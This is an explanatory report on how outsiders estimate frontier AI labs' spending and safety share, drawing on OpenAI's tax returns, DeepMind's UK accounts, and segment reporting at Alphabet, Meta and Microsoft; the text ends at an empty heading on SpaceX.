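# Estimating what frontier AI labs spend, and how much of it goes to safety

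## What a lab's budget contains and what outsiders can see

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) are independent companies, while Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Each spends billions of dollars a year. Investors, policymakers and researchers want to know how much of that goes to building new models, serving customers, paying staff and making the systems safe.

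Labs seldom publish how they spend their money. A private company in the United States generally doesn't have to publish its accounts, and a parent company can report a lab's costs inside much larger totals. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) described Anthropic's losses and expenses as "distinctly unknown" in June 2026, four months before the company filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Even full accounts usually don't show how much a lab spends on each activity, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing between uses, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, has noted. Outsiders therefore rely on reconstructions, which are estimates of a lab's spending assembled from partial evidence.

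### The parts of a budget

The largest part of a lab's budget is compute, meaning computing capacity for AI or the money that buys it. Labs use research compute to develop models, which includes running experiments, generating data and training. They use inference compute to run the finished models, mostly for customers. The same chips can do either job, so a bill for chips does not show how much was spent on each.

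Labs pay staff in cash (salaries and bonuses) and in shares or options (stock-based compensation). Accountants count stock-based compensation as an expense, although no cash leaves the company. Data costs include licenses for text and images, and fees to contractors who write or grade examples for the models. Marketing covers advertising and sales. Overheads are the remaining costs, such as offices, lawyers and finance staff.

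Epoch AI estimated how Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divided their spending. Both Chinese companies went public in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated that compute made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 57 percent of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 62 percent of Z.ai's in the first half. The split between research compute and inference varied far more. Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research compute for every dollar it spent on inference, while Z.ai spent about $20.

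Company accounts divide spending differently. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron published figures from leaked copies of OpenAI's audited accounts. The accounts have four expense lines for 2025: research and development ($19.18 billion), cost of revenue ($7.5 billion, the direct cost of serving customers), sales and marketing ($5.73 billion), and general and administrative costs ($1.57 billion). Compute has no line of its own. OpenAI's $17.2 billion bill from Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, is spread across all four, with $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. The research and development line also includes researchers' pay, so anyone who wants the figure for research compute has to separate the two.

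### One year, several totals

The word "spent" has several meanings in accounting, and they can give very different totals. Suppose a lab collects $10 billion in cash from customers in one year. It pays $12 billion to rent compute ($8 billion for research and $4 billion for inference), $2 billion in salaries, and $2 billion for data, marketing and overheads. It also gives its staff shares worth $3 billion.

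In January the lab buys servers for $5 billion and expects to use them for five years, so its accountants charge $1 billion of the price to this year. Its investors hold convertible notes, which are loans that they can exchange for shares. The lab's valuation climbs, the notes become worth $15 billion more, and the lab records that increase as a loss, known as a fair-value charge. In December it signs a contract to buy $60 billion of compute over the following six years. Leaving out interest and tax, the year looks like this:

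| Measure | How it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $20 billion of expenses, less $10 billion of revenue | $10 billion |
| Net loss | Operating loss plus the $15 billion fair-value charge | $25 billion |
| Capital spending | Servers bought this year | $5 billion |
| Cash burn | $16 billion of cash expenses plus $5 billion of servers, less $10 billion of revenue | $11 billion |
| Purchase commitments | The contract for later years | $60 billion |

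Stock pay increases the operating loss but uses no cash, and the fair-value charge uses no cash either. The servers add $5 billion to this year's cash burn but only $1 billion to its operating loss. The December contract becomes an expense only as the lab uses the service. The $20 billion of operating expenses is the most useful figure for estimating what the lab's activities cost, and it is not in the table's last column. Writers also define these measures differently. For example, one who leaves the servers out of cash burn will report a burn of $6 billion.

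Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 differ widely depending on the measure used. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a charge on convertible notes. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts adjusted operating income for the same period at $1.62 billion.

OpenAI's results for 2025 include at least four figures that could be reported as its loss. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. The net loss was $60.35 billion, mostly because investors' convertible stakes and similar obligations had risen in value. The company's own portion of that net loss, excluding the share of other owners, was $38.53 billion. Without the conversion charge, stock pay and other non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion. Zhao's Chinese article *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* attributes that last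 figure to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Its headline describes the $34 billion of total costs as money burned, although much of that total was not paid in cash.

### Working down from a total, or up from a price list

A top-down estimate starts from a reported total and divides it. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending this way. The news site The Information had reported a projected loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, taxes and the yearly charge for owned assets, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It also reported that training models cost $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took as research compute, and that the gross margin was 40 percent, so serving customers cost 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

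That remainder is the weakest part of the estimate because any error in the earlier figures changes it. A gross margin of 30 percent would put inference at $3.15 billion and reduce the remainder to $2.45 billion, with no change in what Anthropic actually paid. Epoch AI called its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports leave the exact accounting unclear.

An analyst making a bottom-up estimate counts chips, hours and people, puts a price on each and adds them up. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives typical costs for a data center that draws a gigawatt of power: $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To turn these into a single yearly cost, the analyst must decide how long the assets last. If the upfront cost is spread evenly over five years, the center costs $8.5 billion a year, including operating costs. Over ten years, it costs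 $4.7 billion a year. Neither figure includes interest or the owner's profit.

The analyst must also decide how much of the center to charge to the lab. This takes an allocation rule, a convention for assigning a shared cost to one use or team. For a lab inside a larger company, the rule can matter more than everything else in the calculation. In one estimate, Epoch AI assumed, "as a first-pass guess", that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab each use roughly half of their parent's compute. In another, it put DeepMind's capacity anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses mixed AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

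The two methods are prone to different errors. A top-down estimate can get the total right but divide it wrongly. A bottom-up estimate may price every item well and still miss a cluster of chips or a team the analyst doesn't know about. If both methods produce similar totals from separate evidence, that total is more trustworthy than either estimate alone.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

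Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. Applied to AI labs, these principles suggest roughly the following order, though strong evidence low on the list can outweigh weak evidence above it.

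| Evidence, most reliable first | Who produces it | What the producer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Audited statements | The company, with checks by an auditor it pays | Good results, within the accounting rules |
| Statutory filings | The company and its lawyers | A high share price, without lawsuits over false statements |
| Counterparties' filings | Suppliers, such as cloud companies | Large future sales to show their own shareholders |
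| Leaked investor documents | The company, for people it hopes will invest | Fast growth, and losses that soon shrink |
| Press reports from unnamed sources | Insiders, investors or rivals | Often unknown |
| Analysts' models | Research groups, banks, newsletter writers | Attention, clients or subscribers |

A reliable source may cover only part of a lab's spending. Deloitte's auditors concluded that the 2024 accounts of OpenAI Ireland (2025) give a "true and fair view", but those accounts cover a single subsidiary. The group accounts that Zitron saw cover far more but reached the public by a less reliable route. The *Financial Times* independently verified them, which makes them considerably more credible, though Garfinkle still reserved judgment on documents she had not seen herself.

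Statutory filings, the documents a company must submit by law, rank second because they often contain audited accounts but the rest of their content is unaudited. Anthropic cautions on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has not judged its accuracy.

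Suppliers' filings are useful because they come from outside the lab, but a supplier names a customer's contract only when it has reason to. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses these filings to trace Anthropic's purchases. It finds a SpaceX agreement at $1.25 billion a month stated in SpaceX's prospectus, while larger deals with Google and Amazon appear only as part of those companies' totals. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, so they are not disinterested sources.

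Documents for investors tend to contain forecasts, which often reach the public without their definitions. Fortune (2025) reported from such documents that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 and lose $9 billion. Its audited costs were $34 billion, over 50% more than forecast, while its revenue almost exactly matched the forecast. The gap in costs is more likely to come from the forecast leaving out stock pay and other non-cash costs than from overspending, because the loss without those costs was about $8 billion, close to the forecast. Outsiders cannot be sure without OpenAI's definitions.

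Press reports add the risk that a figure will be distorted when one outlet retells another's story. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, based on disclosures to shareholders, that OpenAI had burned $2.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 and that some of its largest expenses were non-cash. A Reuters account of that story, carried by the Cyprus Mail (2025), said the company "spent" $2.5 billion, although the same article put research and development alone at $6.7 billion. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25* gives figures that imply operating expenses of about $12.1 billion, nearly five times the spending figure in the Reuters account. When the source is also anonymous, as with the $8 billion figure for OpenAI's 2025 loss, readers cannot check the figure against a document.

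Analysts' models come last because errors in the sources above carry over into them. Epoch AI draws its data on AI companies mainly from company disclosures, executives' statements and media reports. But when a model's steps are published, a reader can replace a bad input and redo the calculation, which isn't possible with an anonymous tip.

### Why safety is hardest to isolate

Safety spending has all of these problems, and the further problem that no accounting standard defines it. In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, required companies to break down their expenses further, starting with financial years that begin after mid-December 2026. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* lists the five required categories: purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of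 intangible assets, and a category for oil, gas and other depletion. Safety is not one of them, so a lab could comply fully without disclosing what it spends on safety. The rule also doesn't apply to private companies or nonprofits, according to Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASBs New Public Company Expense Disclosures*.

A lab that wanted to publish a safety figure would have to decide what to include, because much of the work that makes models safer also serves a commercial purpose. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to help with a crime, and it also makes the model more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Security staff who stop thieves from copying a model protect the public from misuse and the company from competitors. Filters that screen a chatbot's answers reduce harm, but the cost of running them is part of inference compute, and business customers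 may insist on them anyway.

The invented lab has $20 billion of expenses. If $200 million of that pays for research with no purpose except safety, and another $800 million pays for work of the mixed kind, a strict count puts safety at 1 percent of spending and a generous one puts it at 5 percent. Both counts use the same facts and differ only in whether they include the mixed work. The lab has a reason to prefer the generous count, and its critics the strict one. Safety's share also depends on which total it is measured against. For example, a lab could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety while their experiments used a hundredth of its research compute.

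## OpenAI's tax returns and DeepMind's company accounts

OpenAI and DeepMind both began filing public financial documents when they were small. OpenAI started in 2015 as a US charity, and US charities must make their tax returns public. Google DeepMind grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014, and British companies must publish accounts even when a foreign parent owns all their shares. These documents give exact figures, but each covers only the legal entity that files it, and much of the two labs' activity has since moved outside those entities.

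### What the law requires

Most tax-exempt US organizations must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year, according to *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns. On the form, a large charity lists its expenses by type, such as salaries, rent and travel, and divides each between its charitable program, management and fundraising. It names its directors, officers and best-paid staff, and reports separately what the charity and related organizations paid them. It also names up to five contractors to which it paid more than $100,000, and reports its dealings with related organizations.

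British companies file annual accounts at Companies House, the public register. A large company's accounts normally include its turnover (revenue), staff costs and average number of employees during the year. Accounting rules also require details of related-party transactions, which are those with owners, directors and sister companies. Such accounts can reveal a lot about pay. OpenAI's British subsidiary reported staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). DeepMind's accounts don't allow the same calculation because the company has no employees of its own.

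### OpenAI as a charity, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI did its work inside the nonprofit in its first years, so the tax returns cover nearly the whole lab. The totals and salaries below come from ProPublica. The other figures come from the return data in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* and the site's page on its 2016 data.

| Year | Total expenses | Cloud computing | All pay and benefits | Highest pay |
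|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $2.3 million | $7.1 million | $1,900,000 (Ilya Sutskever) |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | At most $12.9 million | $15.8 million | $748,908 (Ilya Sutskever) |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $30.6 million | $15.4 million | $541,667 (John Schulman) |

OpenAI spent at most $12.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, because that was its total spending on everything other than pay. The total comes from its 2018 tax return, which repeats the previous year's main totals.

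OpenAI's total expenses rose by $22.9 million between 2017 and 2018, while its spending on pay fell slightly. Cloud computing made up 59 percent of expenses in 2018, up from 21 percent in 2016. The 2018 share is in line with Epoch AI's estimates for three developers in 2025. OpenAI reported no revenue from its programs in 2018, so compute was already its largest cost before it had a product to sell.

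As a young lab, OpenAI paid its staff unevenly. Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director, received $1.9 million in 2016, less than half of it base salary. That was over a quarter of OpenAI's total pay for the year. The researcher Ian Goodfellow received $808,243, but most of the staff earned far less, so multiplying the number of researchers by the pay listed on the tax return would give much too high a total.

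Dividing the pay bill by the number of employees has the opposite problem, giving too low a figure when a lab is hiring quickly. OpenAI reported 52 employees for 2016 and 113 for 2018, which gives an average cost of about $136,000 per employee in both years. But the form counts everyone who worked there at any point in the year, including people who joined in December or left in January, so the average for a full year of work would be higher.

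The totals are reliable. The $51,549,009 of expenses on the 2018 return matches OpenAI's audited accounts to the dollar. Revenue did not match, because a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2018 explains that OpenAI recorded the gift in its accounts when it was pledged and on its tax return when it was paid. The 2016 figures are somewhat weaker evidence because OpenAI had no audit that year.

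The cloud figure is a reliable record of what OpenAI was charged, but it shows little about how OpenAI used the computing. OpenAI reported the whole amount under its charitable program, without separating experiments from final training runs, the single runs that produce a released model. It also did not name the supplier. Its list of large contractors for 2018 has two law firms and a security company, and the largest payment to any of them was $368,000. If a cloud company gave OpenAI a discount, the figure would understate how much computing it used.

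### The lab moves out of the return

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, and moved most of its work there. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million in one year. Individual researchers' pay also reflected the change. In 2019 Schulman received $216,667 from the nonprofit and $250,265 from related organizations. The nonprofit reported salaries of minus $1.26 million for its ordinary staff, probably because the for-profit repaid some of its costs.

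After that the nonprofit's expenses mostly followed its grants. It spent $13.0 million in 2020, of which $10.25 million was grants and only $0.88 million was pay, according to OpenAI's *Form 990* for that year. Expenses then dropped to $1.4 million in 2021 and $1.3 million in 2022. They reached $2.9 million in 2023, when the nonprofit had two employees, according to OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023. In 2024 they rose to $7.8 million, and Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc* lists 22 grants that account for $7.6 million of that. The increases in 2020 and 2024 therefore had nothing to do with the cost of developing AI.

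The nonprofit still has to report its dealings with the for-profit, but these don't reveal the lab's budget. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2021 lists three: $3.59 million for sharing facilities, equipment or other assets with OpenAI LP, $211,009 for sharing employees, and $228,827 in repayments from OpenAI LP. These amounts don't include what OpenAI LP paid its own researchers or its cloud supplier, and the form does not require the for-profit's accounts.

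The 2024 return contains some information about pay in the for-profit, because the nonprofit must report what related organizations pay its directors and officers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received $65,638 from related organizations and $48,036 in other compensation. In 2022, when Sutskever was still a director, he received $312,849 from related organizations. These sums are small for such positions. The form uses pay reported for tax, so shares and similar interests generally don't count until they become taxable. The few people it names were founders, directors and officers, whose pay is a poor guide to what a typical researcher costs.

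The recent returns are close to useless for estimating the lab's budget. The nonprofit's 2024 expenses were about 0.02 percent of the $34 billion in costs that OpenAI's leaked group accounts show for 2025. Its total assets of $14.7 million also don't reflect the market value of the business it controlled.

The returns also arrive late. OpenAI filed its 2018 return on November 15, 2019, ten and a half months after the year ended. By the time outsiders could see that cloud computing had come to dominate the budget, OpenAI had already moved the spending to a company that files no such return. The delay has barely changed. The nonprofit, now called OpenAI Foundation, signed its *Form 990* for 2024 on November 17, 2025.

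### DeepMind's losses and profits

The British accounts cover only DeepMind Technologies Limited, the company Google bought. The lab called Google DeepMind also includes people and equipment in other Alphabet companies. The figures for 2019 and 2020 below come from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, and those for 2023 and 2024 from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

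| Year | Turnover | Staff and related costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £473 million | Loss of about $649 million |
| 2020 | £826.2 million | Not in ITPro's report | Profit of £43.8 million |
| 2023 | £1,526.9 million | £826.2 million | Profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325.4 million | £1,011.9 million | Profit of £174 million |

DeepMind lost money for several years after the purchase, and staff were a large part of its costs. Its accounting loss in 2019 was $649 million, which ITPro described as money the company "burned through," although the figure does not measure cash spending. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its turnover more than tripled. It did not give a specific reason for the jump, and ITPro mentioned suggestions of "creative accounting."

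In 2019 another Alphabet company waived about £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed it from the earlier losses. DeepMind's 2024 balance sheet still contains a capital contribution, meaning money put in by an owner, of £1,114.8 million. A capital contribution goes directly into equity and doesn't count as income, so the waiver did not itself produce the 2020 profit. But it freed DeepMind from further interest on the loans and turned what had looked like borrowing into a subsidy from its parent.

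Outsiders can only guess at DeepMind's cost per employee. ITPro put the workforce at over 1,000, which would make the average cost somewhat under £473,000, but the staff costs it reported were for 2019 and the headcount was from when the article was written. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no average headcount in any of the accounts from 2019 to 2024. DeepMind explains in the 2024 accounts that other Alphabet companies directly employ its whole workforce. FutureSearch cites rough estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 staff in Britain, which would put the £1,011.9 million for 2024 at about £0.5 million to £1 million per person.

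Even that wide range assumes that the costs and the headcount cover the same people. DeepMind's staff costs also include "other related costs", which DeepMind does not break down, and other Alphabet companies may charge it for people outside Britain. The figure is therefore a reliable record of what DeepMind was charged under that heading, but a poor measure of pay.

### A price set inside Alphabet

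All of DeepMind's turnover comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research and development. The fees are transfer prices, meaning prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Tax authorities generally expect transfer prices to resemble what unrelated companies would agree on, so a company that does research for its group usually charges its costs plus a margin. DeepMind confirms in the notes to its accounts that its fees include a margin.

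DeepMind doesn't publish its margin over costs, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In 2024 its turnover was £1,325.4 million, about 19 percent more than its administration expenses of £1,114.3 million, which make up nearly all its costs. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 10 percent. Either year's figures may include adjustments for earlier years, so these percentages may not match the rates in its contracts.

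DeepMind's turnover fell by 13 percent in 2024 while its profit rose by 54 percent. These shifts came from changes in what Alphabet's companies paid one another, not from sales to outside customers, and such payments cancel out in Alphabet's consolidated accounts. Some of the money also returns to the group. In 2023, for example, DeepMind paid its owner a dividend of £175 million after collecting £1.5 billion in fees from other Alphabet companies.

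This makes the "creative accounting" complaint about 2020 less relevant. Charging a sister company for research is ordinary practice in a multinational group, and the 2024 auditors, Ernst & Young, report that they reviewed the transfer pricing policy and tested the calculations behind the charges. The profit does not show that DeepMind's research pays for itself, and the turnover is not the amount the lab spends. For 2024, using turnover would overstate even this one company's costs by £211 million.

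DeepMind's reported costs have a similar problem. Its administration expenses fell by £276 million in 2024, which it attributes to lower recharges, the bills other Alphabet companies send it for things they have provided. Staff and related costs rose by £186 million, so its other administration expenses, which it does not describe, must have fallen from £564 million to £102 million. An analyst who treated administration expenses as the lab's budget would conclude that the budget shrank by a fifth, but Alphabet may only have changed which of its companies paid some of the bills.

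### What the British accounts leave out

Most of DeepMind's computing appears to happen outside the company. At the end of 2024 DeepMind owned information technology equipment that had originally cost £709,000, and it had already written all of it down to zero. The company reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating. A data center drawing a gigawatt would use that much in less than seven and a half hours. Alphabet could still charge DeepMind for computing through recharges, and the £564 million of other costs in 2023 could include such charges. But the 2024 notes don't identify any, so these accounts can't provide a figure for DeepMind's compute.

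DeepMind's British accounts may also leave out staff abroad. Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. DeepMind's directors state that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company". The lab became much larger, but the legal entity kept doing the same work under the same contracts. Researchers in California can work for Google DeepMind without any of their pay appearing in the British accounts.

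It is harder to tell how much of the staff's stock is included. Under British accounting rules, a subsidiary generally has to count shares that its parent grants to the subsidiary's own employees. But DeepMind has no employees of its own, and its whole £1,011.9 million for staff and related costs consists of recharges. That figure includes share awards only if Alphabet includes their cost in the recharges. Otherwise, the awards appear only in the accounts of other group companies. The notes give no separate amount for shares, so stock could be a large part of the total or missing from it.

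DeepMind's accounts omit information that might have helped, because the company uses several exemptions. As a subsidiary whose parent publishes group accounts, it can omit a cash flow statement, so outsiders can't calculate its cash burn. It also uses an exemption from describing its transactions with other companies that Alphabet wholly owns, which make up almost all its business.

DeepMind's accounts appear slightly sooner after year-end than OpenAI's tax returns. A private British company normally has nine months to file, and Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* gives September 30, 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, reached the register on September 27, 2024, three days before its deadline. Accounts for 2025 were due by September 30, 2026. The roughly nine-month delay matters because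 a change in internal billing from one year to the next can move hundreds of millions of pounds.

### Neither lab reports a cost for safety

While it was a charity, OpenAI could have reported safety spending separately on Form 990, which requires charities to describe their three largest programs and give the cost of each. Instead, it reported all its work as one program, which cost $10.6 million in 2016 and $46.0 million in 2018. The 2016 description lists "building a safety team" among the year's accomplishments but doesn't give the team's cost. The 2018 description includes work on a robot hand, a system that played the video game Dota 2, and testimony to Congress, also without separate costs.

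Most of the researchers in the salary lists have titles such as "Technical Staff" or "Research Director", which don't show how much of their time went to safety.

In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind describes its mission as building AI "responsibly", but does not report how much it spends on safety. It also withholds a breakdown of its turnover by type of work. The only research support it lists by purpose is academic donations and sponsorships, which fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024. DeepMind does not say whether any of that money went to safety research.

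## AI labs inside Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

DeepMind's British accounts cover one company in a much larger group. The group's own accounts include everything the lab spends but mix it with the costs of search, advertising and cloud services. American rules require a public company to report its results by segment. A segment is a part of the business whose results the top decision maker, usually the chief executive, reviews when deciding where money should go. If the chief executive reviews a lab as part of a bigger unit, investors see only the bigger unit's results.

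Microsoft's accounts show how the cost of training AI models can become hard to see this way. Until the middle of 2026 the company had three segments, built around Office, cloud services and Windows. *NOTE 8 — INTANGIBLE ASSETS*, a page of notes to its accounts for the quarter that ended in March 2026, explains that all three benefit from spending on AI infrastructure and training, so Microsoft generally divided those operating expenses in proportion to each segment's gross margin (revenue less the direct cost of producing it). In that quarter the Office segment earned 51 percent of the gross margin, the cloud segment 35 percent and the Windows segment 14 percent. A dollar spent on training a model would therefore have added 51 cents to the costs of the Office segment and 14 cents to those of the segment that sells Windows and Xbox games, whatever the model was for.

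Microsoft has since begun reporting its results in broader units. *FY27 Q1*, its release for the quarter that ended in September 2026, has only two. One of them, "Agents and Infra", brought in $76.8 billion of the company's $92.3 billion in revenue.

### Alphabet's central research costs

Alphabet has three segments: Google Services (mainly search, YouTube and advertising), Google Cloud, and Other Bets (smaller companies such as the robotaxi firm Waymo). It reports the cost of Google DeepMind's research outside these segments, under "Alphabet-level activities". According to its annual report for 2025, this category includes certain centralized AI research, such as the development of frontier models for its businesses. The category was formerly called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated", and the development costs of general AI models are among its main contents, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and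 General Information*.

The same category also includes philanthropy, shared finance, legal and personnel departments, and some fines and settlements, so a large fine can raise the total even when research spending is flat.

Alphabet-level activities also exclude part of the cost of DeepMind's work. Alphabet runs its data centers centrally and charges its segments for them, generally by usage, headcount or revenue, according to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. The cost of running the chips should therefore fall on Google Cloud when a cloud customer uses Gemini, Google's main AI model, and on Google Services when Gemini writes a summary above search results. OpenAI's total expenses cover both research and running its models for users, so comparing them with Alphabet-level activities would make Google's AI effort look too small.

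Alphabet has also changed where it reports the costs of its AI teams. It counted DeepMind among the Other Bets until the end of 2022, then moved the lab into its central costs in early 2023. Google Brain's research costs moved there from Google Services after the team merged with DeepMind that spring. In April 2024 Alphabet announced that more model-building teams would move from Google Services to DeepMind. It applied that change from the second quarter onward and did not restate earlier quarters.

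If one of those teams cost $1 billion a year and moved halfway through the year, Google Services would report $500 million more profit for that year, and central costs would be $500 million higher. Alphabet's total spending would not change, but an analyst who measured DeepMind's growth by the rise in central costs would count the transfer as growth.

### Meta's two segments

Meta reports its finances in two segments, Family of Apps (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger) and Reality Labs (headsets and smart glasses). Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's most capable models, is not a separate segment. Both segments use its models, since Meta's AI assistant runs in the apps and in the glasses.

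Meta's Reality Labs division loses billions of dollars a year, mainly from developing headsets, glasses and the software for them. Those losses don't measure what Meta spends on AI research, though the division's name can suggest that they do.

Family of Apps is no better as a guide to the lab's spending, because Meta needs huge numbers of AI chips for its ordinary business. Its recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and ads each user sees, are large AI models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that Meta divided its chips about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. If Meta moved 100,000 chips from ranking Instagram videos to training a model, its depreciation and electricity costs would stay about the same, so the lab's compute could double without visibly changing the segment's expenses.

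In late 2025, Meta signed large contracts to rent computing from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Its chip purchases therefore no longer account for all the compute available to it, and the rented capacity could go to either use.

### OpenAI's loss in Microsoft's accounts

OpenAI isn't part of Microsoft, so its costs don't appear among Microsoft's expenses. But Microsoft owns a large minority stake, and it accounts for that stake by the equity method. Under this method an investor adds its share of the other company's profit to its own income, or subtracts its share of the loss. An investor with 25 percent of a company that lost $4 billion would record a loss of $1 billion. Before OpenAI's accounts leaked, outsiders used the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate what the company was losing:

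OpenAI's loss = Microsoft's recorded loss ÷ Microsoft's ownership share

Microsoft's results for July to September 2025 attracted the most attention. The company reported that its investments in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3,086 million, up from $523 million a year earlier. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27 percent ownership share implies that OpenAI lost $11.4 billion in three months. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* repeated a similar estimate, and heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* put the loss at up to $12.1 billion.

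Both inputs to the $11.4 billion figure are questionable. The $3,086 million is the loss after Microsoft's own tax saving, which is unrelated to OpenAI's results. The loss before tax must have been about $4.1 billion, because Microsoft's next filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026), records a gain from OpenAI of $5.9 billion for the six months to December 2025 and $10.0 billion for the last three of them. An analyst cited the same loss on Microsoft's earnings call, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the increase came entirely from Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI's losses.

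OpenAI's ownership reorganization in October 2025 reduced Microsoft's stake to 27 percent, so that figure is too low for that quarter. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices, using one third as an example of a higher earlier stake.

| Microsoft's recorded loss | Share | OpenAI's implied loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3.086 billion, after tax | 27 percent | $11.4 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | 27 percent | $15.2 billion |
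| $4.1 billion, before tax | One third | $12.3 billion |

Probably none of these figures is an operating loss. OpenAI's operating loss for the whole second half of 2025 was about $13 billion, judging by its leaked accounts and its reported first half, so even an $11.4 billion operating loss in July to September would leave very little for October to December. Under the equity method, an investor records its share of the net result, which for OpenAI that year included the large charges on convertible stakes. Treating the implied loss as money spent on chips and staff would probably overstate OpenAI's spending by billions of dollars.

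The result is also uncertain because the loss could belong partly or wholly to an earlier quarter. Microsoft may record the results of companies it partly owns up to three months late when it can't get their accounts in time.

In its filing for September 2025, Microsoft described the entry only as its share of OpenAI's income or loss. In the next filing, it explained that it calculates this share using "hypothetical liquidation at book value", because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage. Each quarter, Microsoft calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets to its owners at the values in its accounts, and records the change in that amount as income or loss.

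This can make the entry differ from the investor's percentage share of the loss. For example, an investor might have a right to the first $10 billion of a company's net assets and a quarter of anything above that. If the company loses $8 billion and its net assets fall from $18 billion to $10 billion, the investor's claim drops from $12 billion to $10 billion. The investor records a loss of $2 billion, a quarter of the company's loss. If the company loses another $8 billion, the claim drops from $10 billion to $2 billion and the investor records the whole $8 billion. Dividing that by a quarter would give a loss of $32 billion, four times the true one. To calculate OpenAI's loss accurately from Microsoft's entry, outsiders would need the exact terms of Microsoft's claim and OpenAI's balance sheet.

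The method was also nearing a limit, because an investor normally stops recording losses once they have used up the money it has put in or promised. By the end of September 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. It had recorded losses from OpenAI of $1.5 billion and $4.8 billion in the previous two financial years and $4.1 billion in the quarter ending that month, which adds up to about $10.4 billion. Another $4.1 billion loss would probably have passed the limit, and Microsoft would then have recorded less than its full share.

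First, in the October recapitalization, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft's percentage stake fell. Microsoft recorded a dilution gain, which arises when an investor owns a smaller percentage of a company but its stake is worth more in the accounts than before, usually because others have put money in. That gain was the main reason for the $10.0 billion that Microsoft recorded for October to December 2025. Applying the old formula to the $10.0 billion would imply that OpenAI earned a profit of $37 billion in three months.

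The later entries give less absurd results but are no more useful for estimating OpenAI's profit or loss. Microsoft's figures for the full financial year imply a further gain of about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the quarter that ended in September. Under the formula, the $207 million would imply a profit of nearly $0.8 billion at OpenAI. But money from new investors can raise the amount Microsoft would receive in a liquidation even while OpenAI is losing money, so a gain at Microsoft isn't evidence of a profit at OpenAI. The formula was a rough guide to the direction and scale of OpenAI's losses only until September 2025.

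### SpaceX reports its AI business separately

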